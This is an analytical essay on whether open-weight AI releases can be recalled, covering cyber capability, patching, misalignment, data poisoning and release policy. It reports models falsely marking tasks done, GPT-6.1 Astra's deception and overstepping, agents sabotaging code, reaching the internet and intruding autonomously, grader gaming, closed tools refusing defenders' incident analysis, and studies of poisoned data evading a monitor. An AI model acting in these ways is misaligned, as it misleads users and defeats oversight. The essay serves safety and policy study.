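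GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that it was level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. They were writing for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI. The two judgements are compatible, because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can, but may still be worse at it overall.

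Closed models have also advanced. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with the models' safeguards switched off, both broke into a much better protected network in every completed run. If the lag found in July applied to this advance too, open-weight models would be able to do the same in the first half of 2027. A hospital would be wise to plan on four months of warning rather than seven.

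### Can defenders patch in time?

The head start protects people only if users install a fix before the open model arrives. Before they can do that, somebody has to find the flaw, confirm it and tell the people who maintain the software, who then have to write the fix.

Software patches are fairly quick to write but take longer to install. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks on average to patch. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations needed about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack. About 8% were still open after a year.

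Adding two weeks to 55 days gives 69 days, which is well within four months but leaves half of the flaws open. Even after seven months, between 8% and 50% would still be open. These figures predate the large number of flaws that AI has since found, so organisations may now patch faster because they are more alarmed, or slower because they have more to install. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

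A security fix can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in the source code before they reach users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the information available on the day each version came out and up to 48 hours to work. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it. The fastest attack took 12 hours. Attacking each version cost about $1,000, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing.

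The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a previously unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release, which should make similar attacks harder. The same approach failed against Chrome after similar spending. Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

Even so, the experiment shows that the lag between open and closed models offers no protection once a published fix reveals a flaw. Protection then depends on how many days pass between the fix becoming public and users installing it. Both browsers now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow. They advise developers to keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship.

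### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use the head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners by late May. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical. Mozilla had the clearest success, finding and fixing 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Fixing widely used software also protects organisations that have no access to the model.

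Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and by 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. In the commentary *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected that hardly anything had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The May update he was criticising had reasonably explained that few flaws were patched because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had yet to pass.

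That explanation had weakened by late summer. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for a company that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings, about one in ten had reached a maintainer and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, a difference Garrity could not reconcile. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

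Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing began. Around that time, about nine-tenths of Anthropic's findings in open-source code had not yet reached the people who could fix them. Many of those findings were minor or mistaken, and GLM-5.3 would not necessarily find the same ones. But the delay came mostly from the time people needed to check and report findings, and a model that is better at finding flaws gives them more to check and report. Companies that fix their own code avoid much of this work. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws.

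Suppose early access lets defenders find 80% of the flaws that the coming open model could find, and users install fixes for 70% of those in time. That removes 56% of the flaws and leaves 44%. Finding every flaw would reduce the remainder to 30%, but installing every fix in time would reduce it to 20%. Past a certain point, funding maintainers and making updates easier therefore does more good than building a better scanner.

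### Attacks since the summer

In early November, within months of GLM-5.3's release, the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

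Three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using agent software built for security testing. The agency said this software had become cheap to run because of capable open models and illegal resellers of access to hosted models. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but the agency did not single out any model.

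The attackers exploited old weaknesses, including forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. The NCSC thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. If so, extra login checks and an inventory of old passwords would have done much more to stop this wave than patching the obscure flaws that Mythos Preview finds. The attacking software is also noisy and easy to detect, at least for now.

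Defenders can use AI agents too, but Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that they can't yet do so as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One reason is that mistakes harm defenders more. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can try another, but if a hospital's own agent wrongly shuts one down, the hospital may have to cancel operations.

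People still disagree about how bad the overall result has been. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. After a run of critical flaws in October, Lambert largely kept that view, though nervously, and expected the software industry to go through an expensive period of adjustment.

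### Open models in defenders' hands

Defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can restrict. In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Decoder, it was a set of OpenAI's models acting autonomously. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed AI tools, which refused because the material looked like hacking. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, used it to go through more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and contained the intrusion.

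NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites this incident as a main reason for the alliance, a group of companies that build and share open security tools. The alliance had more than 120 members by early August, including Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face itself. Members have contributed scanners that look for flaws, software that limits what an agent can access, and systems that record what it did. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a working group that is drafting guidelines under which companies would confidentially share reports of AI incidents and near misses.

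The published results mostly measure how much members use the tools or how well the tools perform in members' own tests. Uber says its system for detecting misbehaving agents covers more than 200,000 sessions a day, and CrowdStrike reports 96% accuracy for a small model that writes search queries for investigators. Neither figure shows how many attacks the tools prevented. Nvidia has a commercial reason to promote open models because it sells the chips they run on.

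The Hugging Face case is good evidence that, in an emergency, defenders may need a model without a provider's filters. An open-weight model can meet that need. Developers of closed models can also approve defenders in advance, as Anthropic does in a programme that lifts some of its cyber restrictions for verified security professionals. Advance approval is of little use to a company that has not applied before the attack begins, or that cannot send confidential records to an outside server.

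### Harms that defence suits poorly

Defence works best when somebody is responsible for the vulnerable system, can repair it and has time to do so. A browser meets all three conditions, but an old hospital scanner or factory controller may never get another update. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but each device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer passes on the fix and somebody installs it.

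Some harms take longer to remedy than any plausible warning would allow. A Western country first approved a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was extraordinarily fast. Preparation for an engineered virus therefore has to start well before anyone knows which virus it will be. Bernardi and colleagues suggest rerunning an election as an extreme remedy for AI-enabled manipulation. Malawi reran its 2019 presidential election because of irregularities unrelated to AI. The second vote took place 13 months after the first, and the president whose victory a court had annulled stayed in office until then.

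People depicted in synthetic sexual images have even fewer ways to protect themselves. Bernardi and colleagues count these images, including images of children, among the harms that open-weight models have already caused. An ordinary photograph of a face can be enough to make one. The victim has no system to patch and may not learn of the image until others have seen it. A child may be too young to report it.

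Platforms commonly detect known abuse images by comparing files with a database, but a newly generated image won't be in it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires American platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. By then other people may have saved copies, which the victim cannot recall, just as a developer cannot recall released weights. For this kind of harm, earlier measures matter more, such as prosecuting the people who make the images and removing models tailored to produce them.

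## What changes if the fault is misalignment rather than misuse?

A misaligned model can do harm even when all its users are honest, whereas misuse, such as making synthetic abuse images or hacking a hospital, involves a user who intends harm. Researchers who study open-weight models have given misalignment less attention than misuse. Casper and colleagues, for instance, sort the open technical problems into five areas, and the first three concern people who tamper with a model to make it dangerous.

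Suppose an insurer runs an open-weight model on its own servers to process claims. Six months after release, outside researchers find that the model sometimes reports a step in a long task as done when it could not finish it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes faults of this general kind in test cases where leading models working as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

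The insurer never wanted false reports, so it has good reason to read a warning and install a corrected version, unlike a criminal who keeps an old version because it refuses nothing. The developer still can't recall the model, but it may be able to persuade the insurer to replace it.

That is easier if the insurer can see the fault for itself. If the fault appears in one task in 20, the insurer will soon find it by running some published test tasks. If it appears in one task in 10,000, the insurer would need to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would probably have to take the researchers' word for it. Replacement must also be worth the cost. If the fault costs the insurer €5,000 a year and testing a replacement would cost €50,000, the insurer may sensibly keep the faulty model and check its work more often.

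Some honest users have little reason to act. The harm may fall on other people, for example when an agent helps a company mislead its customers. Users may even like the fault. The small group that tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its launch liked it. Download counts for older models also suggest that many people who would want a correction never install one.

### The dispute over loss of control

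At worst, misalignment could lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. In their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues deliberately leave this risk out, although it seems natural to worry about it more with models that nobody can recall. They see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes the risk worse than hosting the model does, and say they will add it if such evidence appears.

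Tse and colleagues claim only that open release has not been shown to add to the danger of losing control of a model. They do not call loss of control unlikely. They include it among the red lines that should stop a release, and they warn that models which reason at length have more room to form a harmful aim while their answers remain compliant. There are decent arguments for their claim about open release. The most capable models, which would presumably be the hardest to control, are mostly closed, and a fault in a popular hosted model can affect hundreds of millions of people at once.

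But the same framework contains much of the case for including the risk, since it stresses that developers who publish a model can no longer see how people use it or fix every copy. Tse and colleagues list an ability to game the monitoring of a deployed model among the flaws that could spread from one base model to many applications. If a base model could do that, the checks on many of its derivatives might fail in the same way.

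Usage logs let a developer look for incidents it missed at the time. According to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. Nobody could do such a search for Kimi K3, because any records of its local copies are on machines that belong to many different owners.

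Missing logs also make a lack of reported incidents less reassuring. Someone might think it equally likely that open release has no effect on the number of serious incidents with local copies or doubles it from five a year to ten. If each incident has a 2% chance of becoming public, a year without reports should lower the probability of the doubling only from 50% to about 47%. If each incident had a 50% chance of becoming public, a year without reports should lower it to about 3%.

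Publishing a model's weights may also remove an obstacle to the model running outside its developer's control. A hosted model that tried to do this would first have to get its weights out of a guarded data centre. An agent built on an open-weight model could download them, although it would still need hardware and a way to pay for it. This argument is based on how weights are distributed, not on any known incident.

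Tse and colleagues are probably right that nobody has demonstrated a difference. Leaving the risk out still seems premature when publication removes the records that could reveal one. (Z.AI publishes its own weights, so it has a commercial interest in the question, though that doesn't make the comparison wrong.)

### What outsiders can find in the weights

The main offsetting benefit of open weights is that outsiders can examine them directly. Some alignment research needs a model's parameters and internal activity, which hosted services do not normally provide. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also read all its written reasoning, whereas developers of closed models often show only a summary.

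Inspecting a derivative can reveal something about how it was made. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and found that simple tools could identify the subject from the difference. The insurer could compare a derivative downloaded from a stranger with its public parent model in this way, but a customer of a closed model could not, because it would have neither set of weights.

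Having the weights does not guarantee that anyone can find or repair a fault. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, points out that people have downloaded some abliterated models (models with their refusals removed) millions of times. The uploader of such a model could also have added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. A direction based on a published method for detecting backdoors worked no better than random ones. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. They tested one method on fairly small models, so other methods may do better.

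Outsiders can also try to repair a model through further training. Anthropic has published software for automated alignment research that others can use on their own models, but has not tested whether the resulting improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they don't, a company that buys a repaired model and trains it heavily for its own work could bring the fault back.

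### Training data that passes screening

A developer may discover misalignment only after publishing a model because nothing in the training data looked wrong. In their review, Casper and colleagues listed as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless-looking data that has passed a filter. Two studies from autumn 2026 show that misaligned behaviour can emerge this way, at least when somebody sets out to produce it.

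In the first, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor as it worked. The monitor was only one of several defences Anthropic uses, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that the result also held for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and for Qwen 3.6 27B, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model. If that is correct, the problem is not limited to very small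 models.

The second study concerns faults that stay hidden in ordinary use. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a backdoor once someone adds similar clean data. In a harmless demonstration, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

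Clarke and colleagues suggest a statistical explanation. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together, and training tends to link the German habit to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, so the name becomes the better predictor of the habit.

They found a similar but weaker effect with a harmful trait. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of an assistant gaming the test that graded its work, always with the same system prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the data, the share rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have seen nothing unusual.

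These percentages are weak evidence about larger models. Clarke and colleagues worked with language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, built the poisoned data themselves and did not test pretraining. For the harmful trait, they also reported each training run at its worst point. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open-weight models across 13 datasets, cautions that a measured misalignment rate depends on the data, the model and how it was trained. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in quite different ways.

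Clarke and colleagues mixed the poisoned and clean data in a single training run, so their results don't show that an insurer could activate a dormant fault by fine-tuning a published model on its own clean data. They also raise a related possibility for distillation, which they did not test. If a student model learns from several teachers and one has a fault, the student might show that fault only in the faulty teacher's subject, where nobody may think to look.

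Judging by these two studies, a clean data screen does not prove that a model is sound. Neither study estimates how often such faults arise by accident, and neither found one in a model that people were already using. Developers can reduce the risk by testing the finished model with many kinds of prompt, but they may still miss some faults. Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so some faults will probably come to light only after release.

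### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI found signs of misalignment in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October launch, and on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported its actions accurately.

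Two poor test results were enough to stop a launch because stopping it mainly hurt OpenAI, which could still release a repaired model later. The same results would be weak grounds for asking thousands of companies to replace a model they already relied on. If OpenAI had published the weights in August and run the same tests in September, it could have issued a warning and a better version, but the faulty model would have remained in use.

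Shelving a release does not protect the company's own staff and systems from the model. For that, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes isolated test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. An insurer that runs a downloaded model has to arrange these protections itself. OpenAI also wants checks to start earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it confirmed the Astra decision, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document a leading model's safety before continuing its reinforcement learning.

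Jackson (2026) praised the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but argued that a private company should not make it. Outsiders depended largely on OpenAI's account of its tests. They could repeat the tests on an open-weight model, but usually only after it was too late to cancel the release.

### How strong should the evidence be?

Nobody seems to have published thresholds for acting on a misaligned model that has already spread, but a simple rule can show what they would depend on. Let *C* be the loss that acting now would cause whether or not the fault is real. Let *L* be the loss that acting now would prevent if the fault is real, compared with waiting for better evidence. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, acting now is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

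Suppose 1,000 firms and 50 hospitals use a model that may be reporting failed steps as done. Thorough tests will take 30 days. If the fault is real, it will cost each firm €20,000 and each hospital €400,000 in that time. In the first row of the table, the developer hosts the model for all the firms, and in the other rows, the weights are public. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Who acts, and at what cost | *C* | *L* | Act if *p* is above |
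|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary approval step on a hosted model | All 1,000 firms, at €100 each, which prevents 90% of their losses | €0.1 million | €18 million | 0.6% |
| Public warning | 400 firms check the model's work, at €500 each, and halve their losses | €0.2 million | €4 million | 5% |
| Corrected release | The developer spends €0.3 million, and 300 firms install the new version at €4,000 each | €1.5 million | €6 million | 25% |
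| Hosting ban | 500 firms lose their host, at €6,000 each, and 100 of them continue with local copies | €3 million | €8 million | 38% |
| Replacement in essential services | All 50 hospitals, at €200,000 each | €10 million | €20 million | 50% |

A host can act on weak evidence because a mild restriction causes little disruption, applies to every customer and is easy to lift if the tests show no problem. A full suspension is much more disruptive, so it needs stronger evidence, but the host can lift that too.

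A public warning is the easiest measure to take once a model has spread. Delaying it lets firms go on trusting false reports and lets other people build derivatives on the faulty version. But false alarms make later warnings less effective. If each one led a tenth of the remaining readers to stop paying attention, only about 59% would remain after five. Publishing a backdoor's trigger in a warning would help users check their copies but would also help attackers exploit them.

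Releasing a corrected model after a false alarm leads to needless testing, and a hurried repair may introduce a new fault. The developer can limit this harm by making the new version optional while tests continue. The longer the developer waits to release it, the more derivatives will need the same repair.

A hosting ban can hurt customers who have done nothing wrong, and those who switch to local copies will still be running the faulty model, but without the host's logs. When customers are honest, a host can first warn them directly and offer another model. A ban makes more sense if many customers ignore the warning or if the harm falls mainly on other people.

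Essential services have the most to lose from both waiting and switching too quickly. A hospital that keeps using a faulty model may act on false reports about patients, but a rushed replacement could disrupt care and perform worse. Hospitals can test a substitute before they commit to a switch. Suppose testing costs each hospital €10,000, or €0.5 million in total, and would let them switch fast enough to avoid half of the €20 million loss. Testing is then worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 5%, even though immediate replacement requires 50%.

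The developer can start with the less disruptive measures and use test results to decide on the rest. Suppose the first reports put the probability of a real fault at 10%, which justifies a warning and preparation in hospitals. Suppose also that a test detects real faults 80% of the time and wrongly flags sound models 5% of the time. A positive result raises the probability to 64%, which justifies every measure in the table. A negative result lowers it to about 2%, and the developer should withdraw the warning. But if the fault depends on an unknown trigger and the test would detect it only 20% of the time, a negative result leaves the probability at nearly 9%, and the developer should keep the warning in place.

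With open weights, several laboratories can run such tests at once without the developer's permission, which could shorten the 30 days. Not needing permission also matters because the developer may be slow to warn anyone. A false alarm damages its reputation, while the firms and hospitals bear most of the losses from a delay. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could test the model and publish the warning itself.

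## Does the lack of recall justify keeping weights closed?

The lack of recall is a good reason to keep some models' weights closed, but not all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The dispute is about more capable models, especially about who has to prove what before a developer publishes one.

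### The letters of July 2026

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction the laboratories that make them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and about 20 other organisations published a letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter later reached 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

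The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose banning their release. They argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent teams can find flaws that one company would miss. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

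Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He argued that barring American businesses from using these models would do nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

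Nvidia and Anthropic therefore both reject blanket bans but disagree about what to assume without evidence. The letter's signatories expect openness to help defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants tests to settle it. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

### Publish unless someone shows added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. An open model adds little risk by explaining something about a virus that Wikipedia already explains.

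Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst describes the threat, including the attackers and their resources; estimates the risk that exists without open models; identifies the defences already in place; shows how much risk open models add; considers how easily new defences could deal with that added risk; and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that the six could still be correct but were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

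They also worked through two examples, judging the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for nonconsensual sexual images. Attackers had long used other tools to find flaws, there was no evidence that any had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models. For sexual images, people could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and there were already real victims.

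Supporters of publishing weights can argue that the benefits are visible and widespread, while anyone can imagine a catastrophe. If developers had to rule out every possible harm, they would never publish anything. Keeping one model closed may also achieve little if other models can do the same things. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules that penalise open models would leave other countries to lead in them.

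The main weakness is that publication is permanent, while an assessment covers the risk at one moment. The low rating for flaw-finding relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. By November 2026, British officials were reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and naming capable open models as one reason. The models of 2024 did not cause that rise, but treating the rating as settled would have proved wrong within three years.

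Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete method for deciding on a release. It does not cover the trade-off between benefits and risks, the downsides of keeping a model closed, or risks that nobody has foreseen. The last omission matters a great deal here because unforeseen faults are the ones that would make a developer want to recall a model.

How much risk a release adds also depends on the baseline. A new model may add little risk compared with existing open models but a lot compared with hosting the same model behind good filters. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that the hosted version is safer, since people get past hosts' safeguards too.

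### Require evidence before opening

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, put the burden of proof on the developer. They propose deciding model by model, and opening a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. They note that widespread catastrophic misuse had not happened by mid-2025 but don't accept this as evidence of safety, because later models will be more capable.

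This approach allows for options between full publication and none. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had already examined other ways to pursue the aims of open release. Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards, so the developer can publish. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Testing would also be heaviest for models that surpass the best closed ones and much lighter for models well behind them.

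A model's zone can change as society's defences change. Better screening of DNA orders, for instance, might make it acceptable to publish a model that would have been too dangerous two years earlier, and a developer that had waited could then publish it.

It is hard to decide what counts as credible evidence and who should judge it. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard, so one company could do minimal evaluation and then publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Intermediate access can also fail, as it did when LLaMA leaked.

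The case for an absolute limit is strongest for capabilities that could cause enormous harm before anyone could respond. Amodei's statement for Anthropic gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. Waiting for proof of harm could then mean waiting for an epidemic. A limit fixed in advance is also harder for a company to reinterpret when a launch date is close.

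Critics can object that one company's restraint only delays a capability that other developers will eventually reach, though the delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. A stronger objection is that tests may put the limit in the wrong place, either blocking useful medical research or letting through a model whose danger appears only after someone fine-tunes it.

### What is it worth to keep the choice open?

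Because a developer can't undo publication, waiting has what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to decide later, when more is known. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

Publishing a model is worthwhile if *B* is greater than *p* × *f* × *m* × *L*, where *B* is the extra benefit of publishing the model instead of only hosting it. *p* is the chance that a serious fault appears later, and *L* is the loss it would cause. *f* is the share of that loss that hosting could have prevented, and *m* is the share of this preventable loss that existing models do not already make possible.

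Suppose *p* = 0.02, *f* = 0.8, *L* = €1 billion and *B* = €5 million. If no existing model could cause the same loss, *m* is 1 and the expected cost of publishing is €16 million, more than three times the benefit. If existing models already make 90% of the loss possible, *m* is 0.1 and the expected cost falls to €1.6 million.

The developer could also host the model for six months and then publish it unless a serious fault appears. Suppose the delay reduces the benefit from 5 units to 4, and hosting reveals half of all serious faults. The table shows the expected gain or loss compared with keeping the model permanently closed.

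| Share of the loss not already possible (*m*) | Publish now | Host for six months, then decide | Keep closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.4 | +3.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −1.4 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −11.0 | −4.0 | 0 |

Each policy is best in one row, so people who agree on everything in the calculation except *m* can still disagree about whether to publish. The value of *m* can also fall while the developer waits, as other models catch up, which in cybersecurity has recently taken four to seven months. If *m* fell from 1 to 0.4 in that time, publication would become worthwhile even in the last row.

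The size of the loss can matter more than any of this. If *L* were 10,000, as it might be for an epidemic, the expected loss would be 16 even with *m* at 0.1. The result is also sensitive to *p*. With *L* back at 1,000 and *m* at 1, publishing immediately is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 0.6%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unknown fault that precisely.

Existing models reduce the harm a new model adds through misuse, because a criminal who can't get one model may use another. They often do less to reduce the harm it adds through misalignment. If a new model gives an insurer false reports, an older model that would have done the same matters only if the insurer would have used it instead. For misalignment, *m* is therefore often close to 1. But honest users may install a corrected version, which reduces the advantage of hosting. If voluntary updates would prevent 30% of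 the loss and hosting 80%, *f* is 0.5 and the expected cost is 10, still twice the benefit.

### How small risks add up

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. A year later, Bengio and colleagues warned that judging each release this way can still let total risk grow substantially.

Suppose a novice with the best open model has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen, and each new release multiplies that chance by 1.3. The first release adds only 0.3 percentage points, but after ten releases the chance is nearly 14%. No single developer chose that total increase, and each could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the last.

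The expected harm in the earlier example also adds up. Ten releases at 1.6 each total 16, as much as the single release that the developer would have rejected. That would be acceptable if each release brought a benefit of 5, but existing open models already provide much of the benefit as well as much of the risk. If each release adds a benefit of only 1, the ten together bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 16. A developer that counts the full benefit of its model but only the added risk will release models too often.

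Competition makes this worse. If two laboratories have similar models, each can say that releasing its own adds little because the other will publish anyway. Both may be right, but if both waited, neither model would be available to download. One laboratory cannot solve this alone. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest.

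One remedy is to compare each release with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest competitor. A regulator could ask, for example, how much more a novice can do with today's open models than with those of January 2025. This could overstate the danger if defences have improved since then, so the regulator would have to measure those too. Tse and colleagues make the less precise recommendation to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold for release.

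### Is central control safer?

A developer that can correct a model can also withdraw it, as customers of Fable 5 found in June 2026. Companies routinely retire older hosted models, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that this prevents researchers from repeating earlier experiments. They also object that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, even though very different communities depend on it.

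Closed weights can also leak. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft, but they reported research suggesting that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would get a leading model and could ignore its safeguards. Even so, theft is usually less dangerous than publication, which gives the model to everyone. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model, for example, has reason to keep it to itself.

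The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a developer's control over its customers. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March the department declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

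According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's reasons included the refusal, the company's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, and an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. Those questions made officials doubt whether the software would keep working, although Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. In court, the government said the company might "pull the plug" at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

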